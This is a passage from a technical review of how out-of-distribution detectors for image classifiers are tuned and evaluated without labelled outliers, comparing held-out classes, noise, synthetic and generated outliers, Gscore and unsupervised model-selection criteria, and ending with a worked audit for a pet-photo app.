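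Each detector had 27 tests, covering OpenOOD's outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and two ImageNet-1K networks. The table shows how many times each kind of tuning data gave the highest AUROC.

| Detector | Constants | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| ASH | 1 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| VRA | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
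| PLF | 7 | 3 | 2 | 22 |

In the other three nearest-neighbour tests, noise and adversarial images tied for first. These counts come from the individual AUROCs, which do not always match the study's summary. For example, Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes gave PLF the best result on all five ImageNet-1K tests with ResNet-50, but in their results this was true of only three, and noise did better on Textures and OpenImage-O.

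Tuning on held-out classes gave the best results most often with PLF, which has the most constants and so can most easily fit unsuitable tuning data. On ImageNet-200, PLF's average AUROC was 0.815 after tuning on noise, 0.803 on adversarial images and 0.871 on held-out classes. With the nearest-neighbour score, held-out classes were best in all six CIFAR-10 tests, but by 0.07 points or less, so the number of wins overstates their advantage.

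Noise worked well as tuning data for one kind of outlier, the close-up pictures of surfaces in Textures. For VRA and PLF, it was the best tuning data in five of six ImageNet comparisons on that dataset. This may be because these pictures, like noise, often lack distinct objects.

### How held-out classes compare with real outliers

A harder comparison is with OpenOOD's usual procedure, which tunes on real outlier images. In this table, the first AUROC in each pair comes from OpenOOD's tuning and the second from held-out classes:

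| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.871 → 0.875 | 0.904 → 0.910 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.937 → 0.926 |
| ASH | 0.753 → 0.780 | 0.785 → 0.807 | 0.782 → 0.782 | 0.957 → 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 → 0.905 | 0.930 → 0.928 | 0.711 → 0.715 | 0.902 → 0.899 |
| VRA | 0.889 → 0.874 | 0.921 → 0.916 | 0.778 → 0.753 | 0.949 → 0.919 |
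| PLF | 0.897 → 0.868 | 0.927 → 0.906 | 0.768 → 0.781 | 0.953 → 0.919 |

Across all four benchmarks, held-out classes gave the higher AUROC in 16 of 40 comparisons, sometimes by a tiny margin. Mondal and colleagues conclude that an engineer can tune this way "without an appreciable performance loss". That conclusion is fair for the three detectors with one constant, which never lost more than 1.7 points, but too generous for PLF, which lost 3.0 points on CIFAR-10's near outliers and 3.4 on ImageNet-1K's far outliers. In the earlier comparison, held-out classes gave the best result in more tests with PLF than with any other detector, but the only alternatives were noise and adversarial images.

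Similar results can also have little to do with the tuning method. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score's near-OOD result was 0.906 when tuned on OpenOOD's outliers, 0.905 when tuned on held-out classes and 0.904 when tuned on noise. The choice of $k$ hardly mattered there, so almost any tuning procedure would have looked successful.

On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on held-out classes beat OpenOOD's tuning in eight of ten comparisons on near outliers but in none of ten on far outliers, where it scored 1.7 points lower on average. This fits the assumption behind the method, since a held-out dog breed is a good stand-in for an unfamiliar animal but a poor one for a close-up of fabric. OpenOOD also had an advantage on far outliers because one of the three far datasets, OpenImage-O, shares a source with its tuning images.

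The main drawback is retraining. Mondal and colleagues' class splits required 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for each of the two ImageNet-1K architectures. They report roughly 30 minutes for each experiment on a workstation. If an experiment means training one network, the CIFAR-100 networks would take about 40 hours. They acknowledge that the method could require a great deal of computing power for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. It also removes one advantage of a post-hoc detector, because someone who has only downloaded a finished network would need its training data and enough computing power to train it many times.

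### A less favourable test

Lee and Kang tried the same approach on CIFAR-100 and got a worse result. They wanted to choose a single constant using only ID data, so that the detector would not need outliers. The tuned detector did not match VarRatio, their score with no constant, and the chosen constant varied about tenfold between class splits. They describe this test in two sentences and give no AUROCs, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

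Mondal and colleagues kept the detector fixed and compared ways of tuning it, while Lee and Kang asked whether tuning was worth doing when an untuned score was available. Held-out classes can be better than noise for tuning PLF even if the tuned detector is still worse than VarRatio.

The papers also tuned different constants. In their experiments with a single constant, Lee and Kang tuned the weight on the variance of an image's distances to the classes. Removing some classes changes the set of distances from which the detector computes that variance, which might make the best weight unstable. Mondal and colleagues tuned other kinds of constant and averaged over ten random splits for each value of $M$ on CIFAR-100. Averaging is meant to reduce the variation that Lee and Kang saw, but it cannot help if held-out classes consistently lead to the wrong value. A tenfold change in a constant also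 does not necessarily change the AUROC much.

### Synthetic outliers

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid retraining by making outliers from ID features. Their detector, LogitGap, compares an image's largest logit with the average of the next largest. If $z'_1, z'_2, \dots$ are the logits in decreasing order, the outlier score is

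$$S(x) = -\Big(z'_1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z'_j\Big).$$

An ID image usually has one logit well above the rest, so it gets a low score. The constant $N$ is the number of logits to include. The smallest logits belong to classes unrelated to the image, so including them adds noise.

Liang and colleagues choose the $N$ that gives the largest difference between the average scores of outliers and ID images. The largest logit does not depend on $N$, so they only need to compare the averages of the other logits in the top $N$. Suppose an ID image has logits of 10, 4, 2 and 1, and an outlier has 8, 5, 5 and 1. With $N=2$, these averages are 4 and 5, a difference of 1. With $N=3$, they are 3 and 5, a difference of 2. With $N=4$, the difference falls to about 1.3, so the best choice is 3.

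The method replaces real outliers with synthetic ones, made by blending the features of at most 100 ID images and adding random noise. With CLIP as the network and ImageNet as ID data, searching for $N$ with these synthetic outliers gave an average AUROC of 0.794 on three outlier datasets. Fixing $N$ at 20% of the number of classes gave 0.792. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the search also gave exactly 20%, so the results were identical.

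The synthetic outliers led to a good value of $N$, but these tests could hardly have shown a failure, because Liang and colleagues found that LogitGap worked about equally well on the 100-class subset for any $N$ between 20% and 50% of the classes. The evidence for this range also comes from real outlier datasets, so it doesn't establish that 20% would suit very different outliers.

### Accuracy on ID images

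An engineer can measure a classifier's accuracy without outliers. The engineer can't use accuracy to set a constant such as $k$, because changing $k$ doesn't change the classifier's answers. But accuracy could help the engineer choose which network to use or how to train it.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, Garg and Wang argue for using test accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data to tune a detector. They started with a small test that used handwritten digits as ID data and pictures of clothing as outliers. A network trained on random labels had a test accuracy of 10.7% and an AUROC of 0.843. Training on labels made by grouping similar images gave 94.2% and 0.932, and training on the true labels gave 99.5% and 0.974.

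Garg and Wang then built a detector for unlabelled images. A first network learns features without labels, an algorithm groups the images by these features, and a second network learns to predict each image's group. To choose among four ways of learning the features, they measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier with each. The most accurate option also gave the best detector on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

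Accuracy was a poor guide to the number of groups, however. On CIFAR-100, ten groups gave the highest test accuracy (88.7%) but the lowest AUROC (0.745), while 200 groups gave the highest AUROC of the six options (0.862) with an accuracy of only 79.0%. Accuracy was higher with ten groups because the task is easier, so Garg and Wang look at the difference between training and test accuracy instead. Choosing the number of groups with the smallest difference gave the best AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the second best on CIFAR-100 (0.857, with 100 groups). They describe this as a guideline and not a way to find the exact optimum.

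Krumpl and colleagues' results were much less encouraging. Across their 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet's true labels, and 21 detectors, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04. Higher accuracy helped somewhat up to the level reached by the original training recipe, but not beyond it.

There is good reason to expect some relationship between a classifier's accuracy and how well it detects outliers. With the softmax score, Krumpl and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.907 when they compared outliers with correctly classified ID images, and 0.677 when they used misclassified ones. If those two figures stayed fixed, raising a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise its overall AUROC from 0.838 to 0.861. However, they change because newer training recipes also change the features. Some training methods, such as blending pairs of images, compress the features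 and make ID images and outliers harder to separate. GRAM, which uses correlations within the network, had an AUROC of 0.897 on both groups, so fewer classification mistakes would not improve its overall AUROC.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Garg and Wang's first test compared a network that had learned nothing useful with two that worked well, and their later tests used one type of detector. Krumpl and colleagues compared many networks that mostly worked and many detectors. Accuracy can be used to identify a bad network, but apparently not to pick the best of several good ones. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector alone, and a single accuracy figure for each network can't account for that effect.

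Even in this test of accuracy, Krumpl and colleagues used data that included outliers to tune the detectors that had constants to set.

### Learning from past datasets

An engineer might use results from earlier tests of many detectors to choose one for a new task. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice. A language model turns short written descriptions of datasets and detectors into lists of numbers. A second model, trained on results from past ID-OOD pairs, uses those numbers to predict each detector's AUROC. For a new pair, MetaOOD chooses the detector with the highest predicted AUROC.

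Qin and colleagues tested it on 24 pairs, with 11 detectors to choose from. Its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 alternatives, including random selection and always using the detector with the best past average. A simpler method, giving the descriptions to the general-purpose language model GPT-4o mini, finished among the top three. It consistently chose Openmax, the best detector overall.

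MetaOOD needs many labelled outliers from earlier tasks, though none from the new one. It also needs a description of the new test data, including the outliers. An engineer can describe iNaturalist as "photographs of plants and animals", but often cannot describe what users will upload next year. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when few similar datasets are available. Their test data may not all have been new to the method, since Textures appears in both their training and test lists of outlier datasets.

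### Scores with no constant

The remaining option is to avoid tuning, and a rough comparison between studies suggests that this often reduces detection performance only slightly. On what appears to be the same ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, Lee and Kang's VarRatio averaged an AUROC of 0.882 across OpenOOD's five outlier datasets. The detectors that Mondal and colleagues tuned on held-out classes averaged between 0.826 and 0.884, and only ASH scored higher than VarRatio. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, VarRatio averaged 0.816, the same as the best of the five tuned detectors, although the two groups trained their networks separately and prepared some of the test images differently.

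A fixed formula can still work better on some outliers than on others. On CIFAR-100's near outliers, VarRatio averaged 0.765 across six types of network, below the plain softmax score's 0.781. A score can also be unreliable even when it has no constant to tune. The energy score at its usual temperature averaged an AUROC of 0.836 on a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, but 0.525 on one trained with a newer recipe. VarRatio scored 0.882 and 0.878 on the same two networks.

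An engineer could apply VarRatio without seeing an outlier, but the evidence for preferring it to energy comes from tests on OpenOOD's outlier datasets. Researchers also judged the other substitutes on outlier datasets they had chosen, and a different choice could change the advice. For example, with PLF on the ImageNet benchmarks, held-out classes were the best tuning data in 12 of 15 comparisons, but on Textures alone, noise was better in two of three.

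## Estimating detection without labelled outliers

Engineers need to know how many outliers a detector catches, however they tune it. A deployed detector receives real outliers, but they are unlabelled. Researchers have tried to estimate performance from the scores of the whole unlabelled stream, from general properties that a good detector's scores should have, and from artificial outliers.

### What the scores of a stream reveal

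Suppose the engineer sets the cat-dog detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of held-back pet photographs, and in use it flags 14% of uploads. Some of those alarms are outliers and some are ordinary pets. If $\pi$ is the share of uploads that are outliers, $a$ the false alarm rate and $d$ the detection rate, the flagged share is

$$r = (1-\pi)\,a + \pi d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = a + \frac{r-a}{\pi}.$$

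If 10% of uploads are outliers, the detection rate is $0.05 + 0.09/0.1$, or 95%. If 20% are outliers, it is only 50%.

The AUROC works the same way. Let $A$ be the probability that a random upload scores higher than a random held-back pet photograph. An ordinary pet upload does so half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - \frac{1}{2}}{\pi}.$$

This is equivalent to a correction in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), which deals with data where only one class has labels. If $A$ is 0.548, the engineer gets these results:

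| Assumed outlier share | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 23% | 0.60 |

All three rows fit the same scores. For example, the stream with 20% outliers could contain the outliers from the first row plus an equal number that score exactly like pet photographs. No method that uses only the scores can tell these two streams apart.

An engineer who knows the outlier share, perhaps from an earlier check, can calculate the detection rate at every threshold. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) reduces the estimation of ROC curves and similar measures to estimating such a share. The method requires the known examples to be a random sample of their class, which here means that the held-back photographs must represent the pets in the stream. If a new phone camera has raised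 the real false alarm rate to 10%, the detection rate in the first row is 50%, not 95%.

Even if the share of outliers is unknown, at least 9.5% of the uploads in the stream must be outliers, because the detection rate cannot exceed 100%. To go further than this minimum, the engineer needs to assume that the outlier distribution is not a mixture that includes some of the ID distribution. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) call this assumption irreducibility, and *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) proves that it makes the share unique.

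For scores, this means that pet photographs must sometimes fall in a range where outliers practically never do. Suppose outliers never score as low as the lowest-scoring tenth of pet photographs. If 9% of uploads fall in that range, 90% of uploads must be pets. But 9% would also fall there in the stream with 20% outliers, half of which score like pets. The assumption therefore rules out the failure the engineer most needs to find, a group of outliers that the detector cannot distinguish from pets at all.

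Irreducibility is more plausible for images than for scores, since an image of a fox is never an image of a dog, but the distribution of images is much harder to estimate.

The engineer can at least test whether the stream contains anything unusual. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) notes that without examples of the contamination, this becomes a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. With 10,000 uploads, such a test would easily detect a rise in the flagged share from 5% to 14%, but either outliers or a new camera could cause that rise.

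Dividing by $\pi$ also magnifies the sampling error, especially when outliers are rare. With 10,000 uploads and a known outlier share of 10%, the estimate of 95% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If only one upload in 1,000 is an outlier, a margin of ten points would require nearly 19 million uploads, even if the engineer knew the false alarm rate exactly.

### Gscore

Zhang, Deng and Zheng, in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, tried to predict a detector's performance from the shape of its scores. On a test set that mixes ID images with outliers, the scores usually form two humps, and the detector performs better when the humps are further apart. Their method, Gscore, has three steps:

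1. Split the unlabelled scores into two groups. One version uses K-means, which finds two centres and assigns each score to the nearer one. The most accurate version fits a bell curve to the scores of held-back ID images and puts scores close to its centre in the ID group.
2. Measure the distance between the groups. If their means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best-performing distance is $G = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$.
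3. Convert the distance into a predicted AUROC with a straight line, $\theta_1 G + \theta_0$.

The line's two constants come from labelled outliers. Zhang, Deng and Zheng collected 200 public datasets, which they call Gbench. The images include butterflies, faces, satellite pictures and cracks in concrete. They mixed 150 of the datasets with CIFAR-10 images to fit the line and used the other 50 to test it. ODIN's AUROC on the 150 fitting datasets ranged from about 0.57 to 1, so the collection includes both hard and easy outliers.

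For four detectors, the root-mean-square error was 3.6 to 4.1 points of AUROC and 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points of FPR95. The K-means version had errors of 5.0 to 5.3 points of AUROC. With ODIN, for example, the method predicted an FPR95 of 30.6% on pictures of watches (the true figure was 30.0%) and 58.2% on potato leaves (the true figure was 52.4%).

An error of four points is hard to judge unless we know how large the error from a simple guess would be. On the fitting datasets, Gscore's average correlation with AUROC was 0.852, which implies errors about half as large as those from always guessing the average AUROC. For FPR95, the correlation was 0.971, and the errors were about a quarter as large as those from always guessing the average FPR95.

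Gscore is unsupervised only in that the new stream needs no labels. The 150 labelled datasets determine how the distance translates into an AUROC, so the prediction relies on the new outliers behaving like the ones in those datasets. The two streams with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.74 have identical scores, so Gscore would have to give both the same prediction.

K-means and a related method did worse when the groups overlapped a lot or differed greatly in size. The bell-curve version held up well when the ratio of ID images to outliers was between 10:1 and 1:10, but its correlation with performance weakened as the imbalance approached 100:1. A deployer who expects one outlier in 1,000 images is well outside the range tested. K-means also splits a stream of nothing but pets into two groups, so that version would predict an AUROC even when there are no outliers.

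### Criteria based on the detector's own output

Gscore predicts how well one detector will perform on different test sets. An engineer may instead want to know which of many detectors is best for one unlabelled dataset. Anomaly detection researchers have proposed choosing by internal criteria, which use only the inputs and the detectors' scores.

Two of these criteria, proposed by Goix in 2016, favour a detector that accepts most of the data within a small region. If $S$ is the outlier score and $u$ the threshold, the mass-volume curve is

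$$\text{MV}(\alpha) = \min_u \text{Vol}\{x: S(x)\le u\} \quad\text{such that}\quad P(S(X)\le u)\ge\alpha.$$

It gives the volume the detector must accept to include a share $\alpha$ of the data, so lower is better. The excess-mass curve instead charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume, and higher is better:

$$\text{EM}(t) = \max_u \big[P(S(X)\le u) - t\,\text{Vol}\{x: S(x)\le u\}\big].$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, limited to a square from −5 to 5 on each axis, detector A accepts a strip with an area of 39.2 and detector C accepts a circle with an area of 18.9. Each region contains 95% of the ID points, so C does better on the mass-volume curve at that level. C is the right choice if outliers are spread evenly over the square, because A would accept 39% of them and C only 19%. But detectors A and B accept equal areas, so the criterion cannot show which is better for outliers around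 (5, 0).

IREOS, another criterion, checks whether a detector gives high scores to points that are easy to separate from the rest. For each point, IREOS trains a classifier to separate it from all the others, then averages the points' separability, weighted by the detector's scores. If three points have separabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a detector that puts all its weight on the first gets 0.9, and one that splits its weight equally between the first two gets 0.55. This assumes that outliers are isolated. Similar outliers that form a cluster are harder to separate individually, so the user has to specify how large such clusters might be.

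Other criteria choose the detector whose ranking of the inputs agrees most with the rankings from the other detectors. These criteria depend on the detectors making different mistakes. If most of them use the same classifier's confidence and miss the same airplanes, a detector that finds the airplanes will score poorly because it disagrees with the rest.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven families of criteria on 39 anomaly detection tasks. They used each criterion to choose among 297 models, which were eight detectors with various settings. The table gives the average precision of the chosen model, averaged over the tasks. An isolation forest is a detector that flags points that a few random splits of the data can isolate.

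| Way of choosing a model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.342 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Best criterion based on separating two groups of scores | 0.354 |
| Best criterion based on agreement | 0.404 |
| An isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 |

None of the three existing approaches designed for this problem was significantly better than choosing a model at random. The group-separation criteria failed even though Ma and colleagues gave them the true number of outliers. Choosing by agreement between models helped, but no more than using an isolation forest. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the criteria would be useful in practice, since nobody would train 297 models to match an isolation forest, which trains quickly. IREOS also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

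The isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best model on each task, which left plenty of room for improvement. The comparison slightly favours it, because labels were needed to find out that it was the strongest of the eight detectors on average. Ma and colleagues describe the excess-mass and mass-volume criteria in terms of the range of the scores instead of the volume of the accepted inputs, so their result may not show how well the volume version works.

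Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, reported much better results with an ensemble. The method selects five detectors that agree on which inputs are strong outliers but disagree on the exact order of ordinary inputs, so their individual errors are meant to cancel out. It rates other detectors by how closely their rankings match the ensemble's. On nine datasets, these ratings had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that requires labels. The correlations were 0.61 to 0.88 for a criterion that, like IREOS, is based on separability, and 0.32 to 0.60 for the excess-mass and mass-volume method.

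This result needs a test on new data. Idan changed the definition of an ordinary input after poor results on some datasets, and used other settings that "worked best" in the experiments. Determining which settings work best requires labels. The method also needs an estimate of the share of outliers. Even a perfect rank correlation would show only that the method ranks the detectors correctly, not whether the best one catches 90% of outliers or 30%.

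A more recent test has a narrower aim. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, chose settings for detectors that look for unusual nodes in a network, such as fraudulent accounts. Their criterion treats the $k$ highest-scoring nodes as outliers and measures how far they stand apart from the others:

$$T = \frac{\mu_{\text{top}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{top}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}}.$$

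This is close to Gscore without the regression. The experiments covered ten detectors on up to ten datasets each. For eight of the detectors, the chosen settings gave a higher average AUROC than the median setting, by at most 5.6%. Results also varied widely between datasets. With one detector, the AUROC was 35.6% above the median on one dataset and 45.6% below it on another.

Li, Wang and van Leeuwen prove that a larger $T$ means fewer errors, but their proof uses the true groups of outliers and normal nodes, while the method has to use the detector's own guesses. Ma and colleagues show how criteria of this kind can fail, using the example of a detector that assigns 0 or 1 to each input at random. Its scores form two perfectly separate groups but contain no information. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen therefore recommend the criterion only for comparing settings of the same detector, and only if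 the user roughly knows the share of outliers.

### Generated outliers

An evaluator can also make outliers, whose labels are therefore known. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for the outliers a detector is most likely to miss. Their method, EvG, uses a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One generator rotates, moves or stretches an existing outlier, a second changes its colours, and a third is a neural network that produces new images after training on an outlier dataset.

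The search looks for the $z$ whose image gets the lowest outlier score. It starts from a random $z$ and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is measured in standard deviations of the ID scores. A change that raises the score by one standard deviation therefore has a 37% chance of being accepted. Accepting some increases keeps the search from getting stuck at an image that scores only slightly lower than its neighbours. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps and kept the lowest-scoring image from each.

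The table shows the AUROC of four CIFAR-10 detectors on ordinary SVHN house numbers and on the images that EvG found.

| Detector | Ordinary SVHN | Rotated, moved or stretched | Recoloured | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

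These detectors scored almost the same on the ordinary test but very differently on the images found by the search. CSI may have done well on the altered images because its training used similar alterations. These AUROCs are for the worst cases that a long search could find, so they do not estimate performance on house numbers that users might upload.

The outliers a generator produces also depend on the dataset the evaluator chooses to train it on. A generator trained on SVHN produces house numbers, and a detector's weakness to those may have little to do with its weakness to foxes. When Yoon and colleagues trained the generator on photographs of faces instead, CSI dropped from first to seventh among the 11 detectors that had done well on ordinary SVHN.

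Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to avoid choosing an outlier dataset by building the test from the training data. They train a generator to produce images that look similar to the training images but do not belong to any of their classes. To judge the second condition, they use several classifiers and measure how much they disagree:

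$$I(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(x)\big].$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the set of class probabilities from classifier $t$, and the entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. If one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1 for the same image, $I$ is 0.69. If both give 50/50, $I$ is 0 because their predictions agree, even though each is uncertain. Training rewards the generator for visual similarity and for disagreement between the classifiers. Mukhoti and colleagues then keep only images with a moderate level of disagreement, such as 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10. The resulting ImageNet images contain patches of real classes arranged so strangely that no object is recognisable.

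The generated images were harder to detect than the usual outliers. A large vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O and 0.847 on the generated images. The four transformers tested on ImageNet ranked in the same order on both datasets, and Mukhoti and colleagues say the order was "broadly" the same across their other tests. They suggest that evaluators might not need an outlier dataset. In a separate test, training a CIFAR-100 classifier with the generated images as outliers raised its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.795 to 0.844, while training with CIFAR-10 images raised it to 0.831. The generated images must therefore have something in common with real outliers.

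The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem because most of them compare networks, whose order was already fairly stable in Galil and colleagues' tests. The order of detection scores changes much more, but fewer of the comparisons test it. Mukhoti and colleagues also validate their test by checking that it agrees with results on the usual outlier datasets, which assumes that those datasets reflect performance in real use.

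Their generator defines an outlier as an image that classifiers disagree about. This leaves out unfamiliar objects that every classifier confidently gets wrong, such as the viceroy butterflies that classifiers mistook for monarchs. An evaluator who generates a test set therefore still chooses what counts as an outlier, through the generator's design. Mondal and colleagues found that a similar choice in tuning could change detectors' results.

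### A report for one deployment

Return to the pet app. The engineer has a large set of held-back pet photographs and 10,000 unlabelled uploads, of which the detector flagged 1,400. Before anyone labels an upload, the engineer could report these figures:

| Figure | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uploads flagged | 14% | Nothing, as it is a count |
| False alarm rate | 5% | Pet uploads resemble the held-back photographs |
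| Share of uploads that are outliers | At least 9.5% | The same |
| Detection rate | Between 14% and 100% | The same |
| Detection rate | 95% | The same, and that 10% of uploads are outliers |
| AUROC | Gscore's prediction | The stream resembles the labelled mixtures used to fit the line |
| Detection rate on generated images | As measured | Real outliers resemble the generated ones |

The false alarm rate can have a conformal guarantee. Without a further assumption, the flagged share establishes only that the detection rate is between 14% and 100%, which is consistent with the impossibility results.

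The engineer can narrow the detection estimate by checking a small random sample of unflagged uploads. Checking flagged uploads would reveal little about what the detector misses, because 68% of them are outliers if 10% of all uploads are outliers, and 71% are if the overall share is 20%. Among unflagged uploads, the share of outliers is 0.6% in the first case and 11.6% in the second. In a random sample of 200 unflagged uploads, the engineer would therefore expect to find about one outlier in the first case and about 23 in the second.

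Suppose the engineer labels 200 random uploads from each group and finds 140 outliers among the flagged and 12 among the unflagged. Scaling up gives 980 outliers among the 1,400 flagged uploads and 516 among the 8,600 unflagged ones. The estimated detection rate is then

$$\frac{980}{980+516} \approx 66\%,$$

and about 15% of uploads are outliers. The sample also gives a false alarm rate of 4.9%, which supports the assumption that pet uploads resemble the held-back photographs. With only 12 outliers found among the unflagged uploads, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 77%, but that is a much narrower range than before.

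Labels can be even more efficient if the stream has a known structure. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a classic result for two classes whose mixture can be worked out from unlimited unlabelled data. A few labels are then enough to show which part of the mixture belongs to which class, and the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast as labels are added. The engineer cannot rely on this result because the scores alone do not determine the mixture, so the audit has to measure the missed outliers directly.

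This becomes difficult when outliers are rare. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 uploads are outliers, and the detector flags nine of them along with 500 pets. Even if the engineer checks all 509 flagged uploads, a random sample of 200 unflagged ones will probably contain no outliers. Finding none in 200 is consistent with up to 1.5% of the unflagged uploads, or about 141, being outliers, so the engineer could not rule out a detection rate as low as 6%. Labelling more of the uploads that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, would help if the missed outliers are among them. Finding outliers that score like the most ordinary pets would still take a large random sample.
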